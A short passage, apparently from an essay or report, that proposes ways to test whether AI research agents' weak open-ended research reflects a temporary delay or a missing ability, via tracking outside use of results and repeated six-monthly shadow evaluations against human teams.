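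The case for a delay is strongest in mathematics, because the results improved within months. Open-ended research has shown no comparable rise, and the claim that innovation will come later can't be tested without a deadline. A fair comparison would measure what share of each successive model's results outsiders had used within a year of publication. If there is only a delay, that share should grow as the results age and people catch up, and newer models should do at least as well at the same age. If an ability is missing, the number of results would keep rising while the share that anyone uses stayed flat or fell.

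Researchers could also repeat the shadow evaluations every six months, using new unpublished papers and comparing the agents with human teams. The agents have already shown they can do the engineering, so higher grades from the authors would have to come mostly from better research decisions.
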